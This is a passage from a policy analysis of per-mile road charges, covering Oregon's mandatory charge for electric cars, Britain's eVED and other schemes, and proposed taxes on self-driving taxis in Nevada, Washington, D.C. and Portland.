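Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3991*, the 2025 law behind the mandate, sets the privacy rules. The department and the firms must destroy records of a car's location and daily mileage within 30 days of processing the payment or settling any dispute. They may keep monthly totals, and may keep data for research after removing whatever identifies a person. Police need a court order based on probable cause to get the records. Streetsblog USA's *The End of Gas Pain?*, an account of the state's preparations for the mandate, notes that the programme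 had gone ten years without a reported breach. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a database of about a thousand cars is a much less attractive target than one of several hundred thousand.

A mileage charge is expensive to collect because it needs an account for every driver, whereas a state collects fuel tax from a modest number of suppliers at a tiny cost relative to the revenue. Morse-Miller's *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation* (2025) lists the staff, computer systems and publicity Oregon would need, which add up to about $6.3 million for 2027 to 2029. The Corvallis Advocate's *Large Corporate Fleets, Amazon, Exempt from Oregon’s New EV Road Fees* (2026) gives the expected revenue for those two years as $67 million, so the state's own costs would take about 9% of it. The law also lets the private firms keep up to 10% of what they collect, a cap that starts in July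 2030 according to Morse-Miller. If they kept that much, collection would cost nearly a fifth of the revenue.

The share should fall as more drivers join, because many of the department's costs do not grow with the number of cars. The department expects $103.5 million a year by 2031 from more than 580,000 electric and hybrid vehicles. But the money may arrive late. Streetsblog USA reported that revenue would not start until 2029, which is hard to reconcile with $67 million by the middle of that year.

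### Oregon's rate and the flat fee

Oregon sets the charge per mile at 5% of the fuel tax per gallon, which is what a driver would pay in fuel tax per mile in a car that gets 20 miles to the gallon. That was about the average fuel economy when the voluntary programme started. At a fuel tax of 40 cents a gallon, the charge is 2 cents a mile.

Drivers who don't want to report their mileage can pay $340 a year instead. At 2 cents a mile, the flat fee is cheaper for anyone who drives more than 17,000 miles a year. Because the fee is fixed and the per-mile charge is tied to the fuel tax, the break-even mileage falls whenever the fuel tax rises.

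| Fuel tax per gallon | Charge per mile | Mileage above which the flat fee is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents (in force) | 2.0 cents | 17,000 |
| 46 cents (passed in 2025, rejected by voters in 2026) | 2.3 cents | about 14,800 |
| 60 cents (hypothetical) | 3.0 cents | about 11,300 |

The flat fee weakens the principle behind the charge. Someone who drives 25,000 miles a year would owe $500 by the mile, but can instead pay $340 regardless of mileage. However, a flat fee is cheap to collect and needs no meter. Jones and Bock had recommended the option in 2017 to cut administrative costs.

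For most electric car owners, the more important comparison is with what they pay now. Oregon currently adds a surcharge of $145 a year to an electric car's registration fee, but drops it for cars that pay the road usage charge. An owner who drives less than 7,250 miles a year will therefore save money, while one who drives 12,000 miles will pay $240, or $95 more than the surcharge.

Environmental groups object to the 20-mile assumption. Samayoa (2025), in *Gov. Tina Kotek’s transportation plan could reshape how Oregonians think*, quotes Brett Morgan of the advocacy group Climate Solutions, who thinks electric cars should pay the same as cars that go 30 miles on a gallon, close to what he says is Oregon's current average. The charge would then be about 1.3 cents a mile. Morgan has a point, because over 12,000 miles the owner of a 30-mile-per-gallon petrol car pays $160 in fuel tax and a $25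 surcharge, $55 less than the owner of an electric car would pay. The legislature might reasonably want electric cars to pay more than that, because petrol cars pay too little. But it made the choice by writing "five percent" into a formula, where few drivers will notice it.

OReGO, the voluntary programme, charged 1.5 cents a mile when it opened in 2015. In 2019 the legislature tied the charge to the fuel tax, and by January 2024 the rate had reached 2 cents without a separate vote. The 2025 law would have raised it to 2.3 cents by raising the fuel tax to 46 cents, but voters rejected that increase in May 2026, which also kept the electric car rate at 2 cents.

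This adjusts the rate automatically, but only in response to another political decision. The rate does not respond to inflation, the cost of road repairs or the average car's fuel efficiency, and the assumption about fuel efficiency is the most likely to go out of date. Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *2026 Legislative Summary Report* (2026) describes two bills from 2026 that would have changed this, neither of which passed. Under House Bill 4126, the department would have recommended a rate that could sustain the highways every two years. Under House Bill 4009, it would have calculated each year the rate needed for upkeep if every car paid by the mile. Reason Foundation's *Oregon advances per-mile road fees to replace gas taxes* argues for the approach in House Bill 4009, on the grounds that indexing to inflation or aiming for a revenue target separates the charge from the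 cost of the roads. But if the charge were tied to costs, drivers would pay more if the state managed its roads badly.

The legislature did write a proper trigger elsewhere in the same law. Oregon regularly studies whether cars and heavy trucks each pay their share of road costs. Brennan (2025), in *HB 3991 A Staff Measure Summary*, explains that from 2030, if one group is paying at least 5% too much and the legislature does not correct this within 120 days of receiving the study, a state agency must lower that group's rates by rule. The rule ends once the legislature acts. The law therefore specifies the signpost, the trigger value, the deadline and the default. One of the rates the agency may lower is the fuel tax, so a correction meant to balance cars and trucks could also cut the charge on electric cars.

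### From a task force to 849 volunteers

The legislature gave the search to a Road User Fee Task Force. The task force studied 28 ways to pay for roads before recommending a charge on distance, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Road User Fee Task Force*. Oregon had already been charging heavy trucks by weight and distance since 1925.

Whitty (2009), in *The Oregon Mileage Fee Concept and Road User Fee Pilot Program*, lists the task force's instructions to the department. The system had to cover all motorists, exclude miles driven in other states, protect privacy, credit drivers for fuel tax, and be cheap, reliable and enforceable. Some of these aims conflict. For example, to exclude miles driven in neighbouring Washington, the system has to detect when a car is there, and location is the information that worries people most.

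*Road User Fee Pilot Project Research Evaluation*, from NITC, a transport research centre in Portland, describes a 12-month pilot that began in April 2006. The pilot involved 285 volunteer vehicles, 299 motorists and two Portland service stations. A device in each car measured the distance travelled, and drivers paid for their miles at specially equipped pumps when they filled up. Oregon's transport department also wanted to learn whether the same equipment could collect congestion charges, which are higher at busy times.

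Paying the mileage fee at the pump worked, with little change for drivers or service stations. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Road User Fee Pilot Program* reported in November 2007 that the concept was feasible but that the prototype equipment needed more work before statewide use. Even better equipment would not have let the design charge electric cars, which do not stop at petrol pumps and were one of the main reasons for replacing the fuel tax.

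The department had not foreseen the iPhone, which went on sale a few months after the pilot ended. *Road Usage Charge Pilot Program 2013 & Per-Mile Charge Policy in Oregon* (Oregon Department of Transportation, 2014) describes how officials realised that people who could choose among many mobile devices would not accept a GPS box that the government had picked for them. Officials also had to answer complaints about privacy. So they stopped specifying a device and set standards that any company's product could meet. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep technical options open. If Oregon had ordered equipment for every car and pump in 2007, it would have been stuck with a system that suited neither smartphones nor electric cars.

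The department tested the new approach from November 2012 to March 2013 with two private companies and 88 drivers from three states, eight of them Oregon legislators. The drivers paid 1.56 cents a mile, and participants said the system was accurate and easy to use. The charge raised nearly 28% more than fuel tax would have, mostly because of the cars in the trial. If all the participants would otherwise have paid Oregon's fuel tax of 30 cents a gallon, a 28% gain implies that their cars averaged about 25 miles a gallon. With pickup trucks averaging 15 miles a gallon, the charge would have raised less than the fuel tax.

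The 2012–13 pilot did persuade the legislature, which passed Senate Bill 810 in July 2013 by 24 votes to 6 in the Senate and 47 to 13 in the House. The bill created a permanent programme for up to 5,000 volunteer vehicles. The programme, OReGO, opened on 1 July 2015 as the first working road usage charge for cars in the United States.

By April 2017 more than 1,300 vehicles had joined. Jones and Bock reported that the system worked but had problems that the small pilots had not settled. Administration cost too much, and the plug-in devices were easy to remove, did not work in every vehicle, and reported fuel use inaccurately in some. An Oregon State University study found that rural drivers, who tend to own less efficient vehicles, would mostly pay about what they already paid in fuel tax. In a 2016 survey, most Oregonians agreed that a mileage charge was fairer than the other options presented,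 although it was no more popular than raising the fuel tax or registration fees.

In 2017 the task force asked the legislature to make the charge compulsory for new vehicles from 2026, but the legislature kept the programme voluntary. Two years later it removed the limit of 5,000 vehicles, which OReGO had never come close to reaching. It also waived the registration surcharge for participating vehicles rated at 40 miles a gallon or better and stopped paying refunds to drivers whose fuel tax exceeded their mileage charge.

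On 15 August 2025, OReGO had 849 vehicles enrolled, fewer than in 2017. Oregon had more than 117,000 electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles that April. Even if every enrolled vehicle was one of these, fewer than one in 130 had joined.

This was largely because, once the refunds stopped, OReGO saved money mainly for people who owned efficient cars and drove them little. The owner of a pickup truck had nothing to gain from joining, and the owner of an ordinary petrol car that went more than 20 miles on a gallon would have paid more. The owner of an electric car avoided a surcharge of $115 a year but paid 2 cents a mile, which saved money only below 5,750 miles a year.

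### The mandate and the vote on fuel tax

In 2025 the department faced a shortfall of about $300 million, and lawmakers failed to agree on a transport package in their regular session. The Democratic majority then passed House Bill 3991 in a special session, and Governor Tina Kotek signed it on 7 November. Owners of electric cars already on the road must pay the mileage charge or flat fee from 1 July 2027. The requirement extends to new electric cars on 1 January 2028 and to hybrids and plug-in hybrids on 1 July 2028. The voluntary programme closes in 2031.

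The law covers only passenger vehicles. Electric delivery vans, including Amazon's, are exempt, although they are heavier than cars and spend all day on the road. Susan McLain, who co-chairs the legislature's transportation committee, told The Corvallis Advocate that lawmakers had discussed a fee for delivery vehicles but ran out of time to get it right. They plan to return to it in 2027.

The law also does not cover cars registered in other states. A commuter from Vancouver, Washington, pays Oregon's fuel tax whenever she fills up in Portland, but Oregon has no way to bill her by the mile. A coalition of 18 western states has discussed collecting charges for one another but has not reached agreement. As electric cars spread, Oregon will lose some revenue from visitors that the new charge cannot replace.

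Republican leaders opposed the law's tax increases and gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, but they did not challenge the road usage charge. In January 2026 the governor asked the legislature to repeal the entire law, which would have removed the charge too, as ENR's *Road User Fee Program in Oregon Might Become Mandatory in 2027* reported. Legislators instead moved the referendum from November to May.

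On 19 May, voters rejected Measure 120, which would have raised the fuel tax by 6 cents, doubled registration and title fees, and temporarily increased a payroll tax for public transport. *Oregonians reject gas tax proposal as fuel prices soar* (Dole, 2026) reported that more than 83% of the votes counted that evening were against it. The war in Iran had made fuel expensive, and Democratic leaders did not campaign for the measure. The mileage charge will still begin on 1 July 2027, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation's *House Bill 3991*.

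The result is weak evidence of what Oregonians think of paying by the mile, because they weren't voting on it. Measure 120 would have cost nearly every driver money, but the mileage charge falls at first on a small minority. Fortune (2025) reported that electric cars made up only about 2% of the state's vehicles. That probably helps explain why opponents left the charge alone. However, the same voters had just rejected an extra 6 cents a gallon, and the charge will reach many more of them when it extends to hybrids in July 2028.

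### Britain's charge without a pilot

Britain has moved much faster. In November 2025 the government announced a mileage charge on electric cars, called Electric Vehicle Excise Duty, and in July 2026 it published draft legislation. The charge begins on 1 April 2028. Britain's reason is the same as Oregon's but more urgent, because the government expects fuel duty revenue to fall almost to zero by 2050.

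The UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) sets out rates of 3 pence a mile for electric and hydrogen cars, about half of what petrol drivers pay in fuel duty, and 1.5 pence a mile for plug-in hybrids. The rates will rise each year with consumer prices, so the charge should keep its value, while Oregon's will not. The government expects the charge to cover about 5.6 million vehicles and raise £1.1 billion in the first year, with revenue increasing to nearly £1.9 billion in 2030–31.

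The system uses existing paperwork. British drivers renew their vehicle tax every year, and most cars over three years old have an annual roadworthiness test, the MOT, where a garage records the mileage. When drivers renew, they will report the odometer reading and estimate their mileage for the coming year. The UK government's *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) gives the example of a driver who expects to cover 5,000 miles and pays £150, either at once or in instalments. If she realises after six months that she will drive 7,000 miles, she pays another £60. If she drives only 4,000, she carries a credit of 1,000 miles into the next year. The licensing agency checks her figures against the MOT reading.

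The government has ruled out charging by location, to protect privacy, so British drivers will pay for miles they drive in France. It estimates that these make up about 2% of the total and does not think a system for deducting them is worth the trouble. It also chose a simpler system for plug-in hybrids. Oregon credits hybrid owners with the fuel tax they pay, which requires some measure of their fuel use, while Britain will halve the per-mile rate. This is less fair to drivers who rarely plug in, who will pay full fuel duty plus 1.5 pence a mile.

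A public consultation drew 5,133 responses, 92% of them from individuals, and led the government to change some of the charge's administrative rules. It dropped a plan for extra mileage checks on cars under three years old, which do not yet need an MOT, after respondents complained about the cost and inconvenience. Leasing and rental companies, which would have had to collect odometer readings from thousands of customers, may now use estimates and license their vehicles in bulk. The government also agreed to develop an optional system that takes mileage directly from a car's data connection, and said it would later support refunds when a car changes hands. It did not change the rates, the starting date or the treatment of foreign miles.

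Dropping the early checks makes evasion easier. Suppose the owner of a new car drives 10,000 miles a year and reports 5,000. By the first MOT, after three years, he owes £450 for 15,000 unreported miles at 3 pence each. If he sells the car before then, the buyer takes on the debt. Buyers will be able to compare the miles the seller has paid for with the odometer, and the government plans to make tampering with odometers an offence. The licensing agency can also order a check if it suspects fraud. These measures should catch careless cheating, but a determined cheat can alter the odometer before its first official reading.

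The charge may also slow the switch to electric cars. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, estimated that the charge and related measures would reduce sales by about 120,000, or 2%, over the six years to 2030–31. In the four months after the announcement, sales were more than 10% above its forecast. We can infer little about the charge's effect from this, because the charge was still more than two years away and the government had increased its grants to buyers at the same time.

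### Hawaii and New Zealand

Hawaii uses a simple version of the charge, billing drivers 0.8 cents a mile based on an annual odometer reading (Macumber-Rosin and Hoffer, 2024, *Vehicle Miles Traveled Taxes Rollout Across States*). The programme opened in 2025 and becomes compulsory for electric cars in 2028 and for all light vehicles by 2033. Odometer readings suit Hawaii unusually well because nobody can drive from there to another state.

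New Zealand has by far the longest experience of charging drivers by distance. Owners of diesel vehicles have bought licences for each 1,000 kilometres since the late 1970s, and the government extended the system to electric cars in April 2024, at NZ$76 per 1,000 kilometres. In 2025 it announced plans to move petrol cars to distance charges too. Because the diesel charge was compulsory, New Zealand had decades of evidence about enforcement before it began charging electric cars.

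### What volunteers could and could not show

Oregon's pilots showed that private firms can count miles, credit fuel tax and send accurate bills, and that drivers can use the system without much trouble. The pilots were perhaps most useful for the problems they exposed. Because of those problems, the state moved away from collecting at the pump and from choosing a device for everyone, and it learned that collection was expensive while the programme was still small enough to change.

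However, volunteers are a poor guide to revenue, because they could choose whether to join and OReGO's terms mostly suited people who drove little. A compulsory programme will include sales representatives and long-distance commuters, many of whom will choose the flat fee. Revenue depends on how many do, and no pilot tested the choice between 2 cents a mile and a flat $340 on people who had to pick one.

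They are an even worse guide to evasion, because anyone who wants to avoid the charge can stay out of the programme. Jones and Bock noted that drivers could easily remove the plug-in devices, which was a nuisance for OReGO's administrators at the time but will be a way to avoid tax from July 2027. Regulatory sandboxes for AI have a similar weakness, since firms choose whether to apply.

Low enrolment also doesn't clearly show that drivers rejected the idea. Some people may have disliked being tracked, but others had nothing to gain, and surveys found that many drivers barely understood how the fuel tax worked. James Whitty, who led the early work at the department, told an online forum in February 2026 that Oregon had "1,000 volunteers for 10 years" and would soon see hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Engineers got plenty of practice in those years, but politicians learned almost nothing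 about how people would respond to a mandatory charge.

A compulsory trial would have taught the state more. The legislature could have picked 2,000 electric cars at random, required their owners to pay for two years and sent inspectors to check a sample of odometers. It would have learned how many drivers chose the flat fee, how many cheated and how many complained. Taxing people by lottery is hard to defend politically, though the state could have refunded whatever participants paid above the ordinary surcharge.

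Oregon's phased start will help with this, but the phases are too close together. Samayoa reported that current owners would sign up when they renewed their registration, which they do every two years. If renewals are spread evenly, only about a quarter of existing electric cars will have joined when the charge extends to new ones in January 2028, and about half when it reaches hybrids six months later. The department will have little time to find out whether the first drivers are paying before it has to enrol the next and much larger group.

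Britain's charge will be mandatory from the start, so it will produce evidence from millions of drivers in its first year. That evidence will not cover new cars, where evasion is easiest, because a car registered in April 2028 will normally have its first MOT in April 2031. The government forecasts that it will have collected about £4.4 billion by then.

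## Taxes on self-driving cars proposed before the cars arrived

Oregon's mileage charge applies to cars that people already own. From 2016, a few American legislators tried the harder task of taxing self-driving vehicles that nobody could yet buy or hire. Their usual reason, like Oregon's, was the decline in fuel tax revenue. Later proposals were also meant to discourage taxis from circling the streets empty.

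### Tennessee, Massachusetts and a federal proposal

The best known of these taxes never became law. Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1561*, as first introduced, would have charged self-driving vehicles 1 cent a mile if they had two axles and 2.6 cents a mile if they had more, as large trucks do. It would have split the revenue among the state highway fund (60%), counties (20%), towns and cities (10%) and the general budget (10%), but it left the revenue department to decide how to count miles.

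The drafters had to guess what they were taxing, because in 2016 nobody knew whether self-driving cars would use petrol or electricity, or whether families or large fleets would own them. They applied the tax to any vehicle equipped with a self-driving system, so an owner would apparently have owed it even on miles she drove herself. They gave no credit for fuel tax, so the owner of a petrol car would have paid both taxes.

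Tennessee did not enact this tax, though accounts of early self-driving law often state that it did. The version that legislators passed on 18 April 2016, Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 927* (2016), consists of two new definitions of "autonomous technology" and a start date. It is unclear why the tax disappeared. The state's main law on self-driving cars, Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474*, came a year later. It allows cars to operate without a human driver and bars cities from prohibiting or regulating them. The act's heading lists the part of the state code that deals with taxes, but none of its sections changes that part. Legislators planned for revision of the act's insurance rules by attaching an expiry date and a compulsory review, but they did not address revenue.

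In 2017 two Massachusetts state senators introduced bills to tax self-driving cars 2.5 cents a mile, but these also failed to become law. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank in Washington, proposed a federal tax of 1 cent a mile. Paul Lewis, who wrote Eno's proposal, assumed that companies would run most self-driving cars in fleets and could pay the tax as part of their operating costs. He expected this to be much easier politically than charging every driver by the mile, because the government would not have to fit meters to private cars or track their owners.

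### Nevada's fare tax

Nevada took a different approach in 2017, six years after its first law on self-driving vehicles, by extending an existing tax. Since 2015 the state had taken 3% of fares from taxis, ride-hailing companies such as Uber and most other passenger services. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) applied the same rate to companies that connect passengers to driverless cars, so a $15 fare generates 45 cents in tax whether or not a human is driving.

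The legislature therefore did not have to predict how far the cars would travel or what would power them. It needed only the fare, which a company must record anyway to charge its customers. But the tax does not account for what is new about the cars. A company pays no more for a taxi that drives ten empty miles between passengers than for one that drives none, and a family that buys a self-driving car pays nothing under the tax.

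It is unclear whether driverless companies have yet paid any of this tax. A company that offers free rides during a trial owes nothing, because the tax is 3% of the fare. The tax is in a chapter of state law, Nevada Legislature's *Taxes on Passenger Carriers*. The section of that chapter that divides the proceeds between the highway fund and the general budget still lists only the three older taxes, although the driverless tax refers to that section. This looks like an oversight that a legislature is unlikely to notice until the tax raises money.

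Few states could copy Nevada without creating a new tax. Fox (2019), in *The Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on State Tax Revenue*, counted ten states that taxed taxi rides and seventeen that taxed limousines.

### A forecast of lost revenue

William Fox, an economist at the University of Tennessee, wrote that paper for the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research foundation. He wanted to know how much revenue states would lose if they kept their existing taxes while people moved to self-driving cars. He assumed the cars would be electric, shared and owned by fleets. For each of six states, he extended the 2000–16 trend in each vehicle tax to 2025, then compared revenue in 2030 and 2040 with and without the new cars.

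He ran four scenarios because he could not predict how fast the change would happen or how many cars people would need. The results for California in 2040 show how much the answer depends on these two unknowns.

| Time for self-driving cars to take over | Vehicles needed, compared with today's pattern | California's loss in 2040 | Share of all state tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 50% | $23.6 billion | 6.0% |
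| 30 years | 60% | $10.2 billion | 2.6% |
| 30 years | 100% | $3.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 50 years | 60% | $6.1 billion | 1.6% |

The two 30-year scenarios differ only in the number of vehicles, but the loss is almost three times as large in the one with fewer vehicles. Nearly two-thirds of that larger loss therefore depends on people giving up their own cars and sharing, which few Americans had been asked to do when Fox wrote.

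Once the change is complete and half as many vehicles are enough, the loss would range from 2.0% of all tax revenue in New York to 9.2% in Texas. New York would lose the least because it raises little from vehicles. New Hampshire would lose 4.8% and Ohio 7.3%. Tennessee, which had dropped its mileage tax three years earlier, would lose 8.7%.

These are illustrations of risk more than predictions. Fox left out how drivers or legislators might respond, the taxes that a changing car industry would pay, and any savings in government spending. Forecasts of adoption at the time were no more certain. He cites a Standard & Poor's forecast that self-driving cars would make up 2% to 30% of sales by 2030. The head of Uber's self-driving unit expected to run cars without safety drivers in parts of five or six cities in 2020, but Uber agreed to sell the unit that December.

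### What Waymo's cars did in California

By 2025 the forecasts could be compared with real figures. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had 1,429 vehicles in California that August. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, MIT transport researcher Awad Abdelhalim calculates that Waymo's commercial service covered more than 66.7 million miles in the state in 2025. If the whole fleet was in service, each vehicle drove an average of about 46,700 miles, roughly four times as far as the average California driver. The cars had a passenger aboard 54% of the time.

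Fox was right about the type of vehicle, since Waymo's fleet is electric and shared. The mileage also gives some support to his assumption that one shared car can replace two private ones. If the cars carried passengers for 54% of their miles, as they did for 54% of their time, each covered about 25,000 miles with passengers, a little over twice what an average driver covers. This estimate is generous, because a fleet also has to be big enough for rush hour. The change was much slower than in his fastest scenario, in which a third of it would be complete by 2030. Waymo's fleet was less than 0.005% of the cars registered in California.

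The table applies the proposed taxes, including two rates that Washington, D.C. considered in 2026, to Waymo's 66.7 million miles. Abdelhalim estimates that drivers of petrol SUVs getting 22 miles to the gallon would have paid more than $2.7 million in state and federal fuel taxes over the same distance, or about 4 cents a mile.

| Tax | Rate per mile | Yield for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee bill and Eno proposal | 1 cent | $0.67 million |
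| Massachusetts bills | 2.5 cents | $1.67 million |
| Fuel tax equivalent | about 4 cents | $2.7 million |
| Washington, D.C., revised bill | 7.5 cents | $5.0 million |
| Washington, D.C., original bill | 15 cents | $10.0 million |

The early proposals would have replaced between a quarter and just over 60% of the fuel tax. The comparison is a little unfair to Tennessee because its fuel tax is much lower than California's. At the state rates Fox lists for 2018, a Tennessee driver whose car got 26 miles to the gallon also paid about 1 cent a mile in state fuel tax.

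Even the highest rate would raise very little compared with a state's budget. California collected about $22 billion from vehicles in 2016, and $10 million is less than 0.05% of that. A state would therefore lose little revenue by waiting a few years to tax self-driving taxis. The case for taxing them early has to rest on how the tax would change behaviour, or on how hard it would be to introduce later.

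Parking costs may have more influence than fuel costs on whether empty cars keep driving. Waymo's cars spent 3.5 million hours between dropping off one passenger and picking up the next, none of it in designated parking spaces. Abdelhalim estimates that parking for that long in downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles would have cost $17 million to $27 million, or roughly $5 to $8 an hour. The operator of a car circling at 12 miles an hour would pay $1.80 an hour in tax at 15 cents a mile. Unless electricity and wear make up the difference, circling would still cost less than parking, so a mileage tax would have to be high to discourage it, or the city would have to charge for kerb space too.

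### Washington, D.C. and Portland in 2026

Washington, D.C.'s bill was far more ambitious than the proposals of 2016 and 2017. Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transport committee, introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* in May 2026. Its tax of 15 cents a mile was meant to deter empty cars from circling in search of riders, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

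The entry fees were even higher. *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, puts them at $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit, compared with $5,500 for a ride-hailing company with human drivers. An operator with 200 cars would have paid $10,000 per car each year in fees, plus about $7,000 in tax if its cars drove as much as those in Waymo's California fleet.

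The Innovation Majority Institute, a policy group that follows self-driving law, warned that the charges could make the city uneconomical for operators. It expected them to owe the city's existing 6% tax on ride-hailing revenue as well, although Sidley thought the bill was unclear on this. The two taxes would come to $1.65 on a five-mile ride costing $15, counting only the miles with the passenger aboard. But the mileage tax would also have applied to empty miles. If cars drove empty as much as Waymo's did in California, the ride would take more than nine miles of driving and the taxes would reach about $2.29, or 15% of the fare.

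The bill's July hearing lasted ten hours. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reported that industry objected to the mileage tax, business and community groups wanted a per-trip fee instead, and unions opposed the bill out of concern for safety and the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers. The Institute for Progress's *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* supported the bill but recommended that the council apply the mileage tax to every ride-hailing trip, with or without a human driver.

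Allen's revised bill of 9 November halved the tax to 7.5 cents. It also cut the application fee to $15,000 and replaced the $5 million permit with a charge of $750 per vehicle (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Half the money left after the city's costs would have gone to public transport. The tax would have raised at most about $2.8 million a year, if the city had reached its limit of 800 vehicles and each had driven as far as Waymo's do in California.

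Three days later the committee voted the bill down, Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. By then the argument was mostly about jobs and public safety, according to Collins (2026) in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. Halving the tax had met the companies' complaint but had not satisfied the unions, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the public would accept a mileage tax.

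Portland's approach is closer to Nevada's. The city has charged Uber and Lyft 50 cents a ride since 2015, according to the City of Portland. In early 2026, the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Updates to TRN-14.34 (Automated Vehicles)* proposed permits for self-driving taxis, with permit fees and a surcharge on each ride. In July, a council committee also discussed a fee per mile and a fee to retrain drivers who lose their work. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) quotes Councilor Mitch Green saying the retraining fees were "going to be large". Another councilor wanted to ban the cars altogether.

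The city had still not settled the matter in early December. In October, Waymo was seeking a permit while a drivers' union campaigned against it (Biggers, 2026, *'Waymo?*). On 2 December, *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (106.7 The Eagle, 2026) reported that firefighters wanted the council to address their concerns before allowing the cars.

Portland's councillors want their rules in place before the state legislature meets in 2027 because they fear preemption, meaning the state would bar the city from making its own rules. A state bill that failed in 2026 would have banned local taxes and fees specific to self-driving vehicles but allowed those that competing taxi services also pay, according to BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* (2026). Under that bill, Portland could have extended its 50-cent fee to driverless cars but could not have added a mileage tax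 that applied only to them.

### Taxing early and choosing the base

Fox argues that states should reform their taxes before "vested interests develop around the industry". Washington's experience fits his warning. By 2026 companies, unions and campaigners were organised, more than 80 people and groups testified, and the mileage rate fell by half in six months. But Tennessee's tax was dropped in 2016, when no company there had a driverless taxi business to defend, so acting early doesn't guarantee that a tax will pass easily.

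An early tax also lets companies plan for it before they choose a city, whereas a company that has already bought cars and set fares will treat a new tax as a change in the terms. Collection should be simple for fleets, which already track and report their mileage. Abdelhalim calls them an ideal first case for a mileage fee for this reason. Taxing fleets would also avoid the cost of running accounts for hundreds of thousands of drivers, a serious problem in Oregon.

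How likely the tax is to deter a useful technology depends mainly on the rate. At 1 cent a mile, the five-mile ride in the Washington example would be taxed about 9 cents, too little to keep many companies away. Fifteen cents a mile plus $6 million in advance could well deter them, particularly a small firm that has no other city to spread its costs over. If the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, delaying them would also mean more deaths. The tax would be easier to defend if it also covered human-driven rides, since a passenger who switches from a taxed driverless car to an untaxed Uber takes up just as much road space.

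Choosing the wrong tax base is harder to correct, because the right one depends on what the tax is for. A state replacing lost fuel tax should charge electric vehicles by the mile, whether or not a person is driving. A city worried about congestion should charge for miles driven on crowded streets, and perhaps charge more when the car has no passengers. A share of the fare is a reasonable base for a tax that pays to retrain drivers, because it grows with the business that replaces them. The Tennessee bill taxed vehicles for having a self-driving system, which doesn't fit any of these aims well.

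Extending an existing tax, as Nevada did, avoids that mistake but ignores empty miles. A legislature can add a charge for them later if they become a problem, provided it has kept the power to do so. Nevada's 2017 law also forbids local governments from imposing any tax or fee on self-driving vehicles or their operators. Las Vegas therefore cannot charge for empty miles itself and would have to persuade the state to act.

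## Self-driving car laws passed before deployment

When Nevada passed its law on self-driving cars in 2011, no company was selling them or carrying paying passengers in them. Other states soon followed, and most had to rewrite their laws within a few years.

### Google's bill in Nevada

Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* recounts how David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, met one of the leaders of Google's self-driving car project at a Las Vegas trade show in January 2011. Google had already driven its test cars more than 100,000 miles in California with a person behind the wheel. The company worried that if legislators acted only after a bad crash, they could set the technology back by years. Goldwater advised Google to start seeking legislation in Nevada, where the legislature preferred light regulation, and Google hired him.

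In April 2011, Goldwater presented Assembly Bill 511, which covered self-driving cars and parking for electric cars, to a committee. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011), he argued that "getting the law ahead of technology" would attract engineering and manufacturing firms at no cost to the state. When one member asked whether the companies would commit to developing the cars in Nevada, Goldwater said that was hard to promise. When another asked whether the cars were five years away, he said billionaires and engineers were still arguing about that. The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 36 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate, and it became law in June.

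A very short section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 482A.100* (2013), ordered the Department of Motor Vehicles to adopt regulations authorising self-driving cars on the state's highways. The regulations had to cover vehicle requirements, insurance, minimum safety standards and testing, confine testing to specified areas, and include anything else the department thought necessary. This is delegated power, the authority a legislature gives an agency to write or change the details of a law. The bill also created a driving licence endorsement, a note on an ordinary licence that allows the holder to use a self-driving car. An earlier draft had called for a new class of licence, but the department asked for an endorsement because it could set one up without extra money.

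The department then had a few months to write rules for a technology its staff did not know. Its director, Bruce Breslow, shelved other projects to find the $200,000 it needed. Google's lawyer David Estrada attended the drafting meetings, and Breslow credited him with making the rules shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, described one session where Google, rather than the department, answered carmakers' suggestions. The legislature had left the details to the department, but much of the expertise came from Google, which had asked for the law.

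The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) took effect on 1 March 2012. It required companies that wanted to test to put two people in each car, get approval for each testing area, and post a bond of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars. They also had to show that their cars had already driven 10,000 miles in self-driving mode. Blackman (2012), in *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law*, asked how a company could drive those miles before it had a licence. Google had driven them in California, which required no licence at the time. Nevada's mileage requirement therefore relied on other states having no rules, and it was much easier for Google to meet than for a newcomer.

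### Were the cars already legal?

Ryan Calo, another Stanford legal scholar, doubted that self-driving cars had been illegal before Nevada's law, though many news reports treated the law as legalising them. In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, Calo (2011) reasoned that a car may drive itself if no law forbids it. When the governor signed the bill, Calo added that he knew of no such law.

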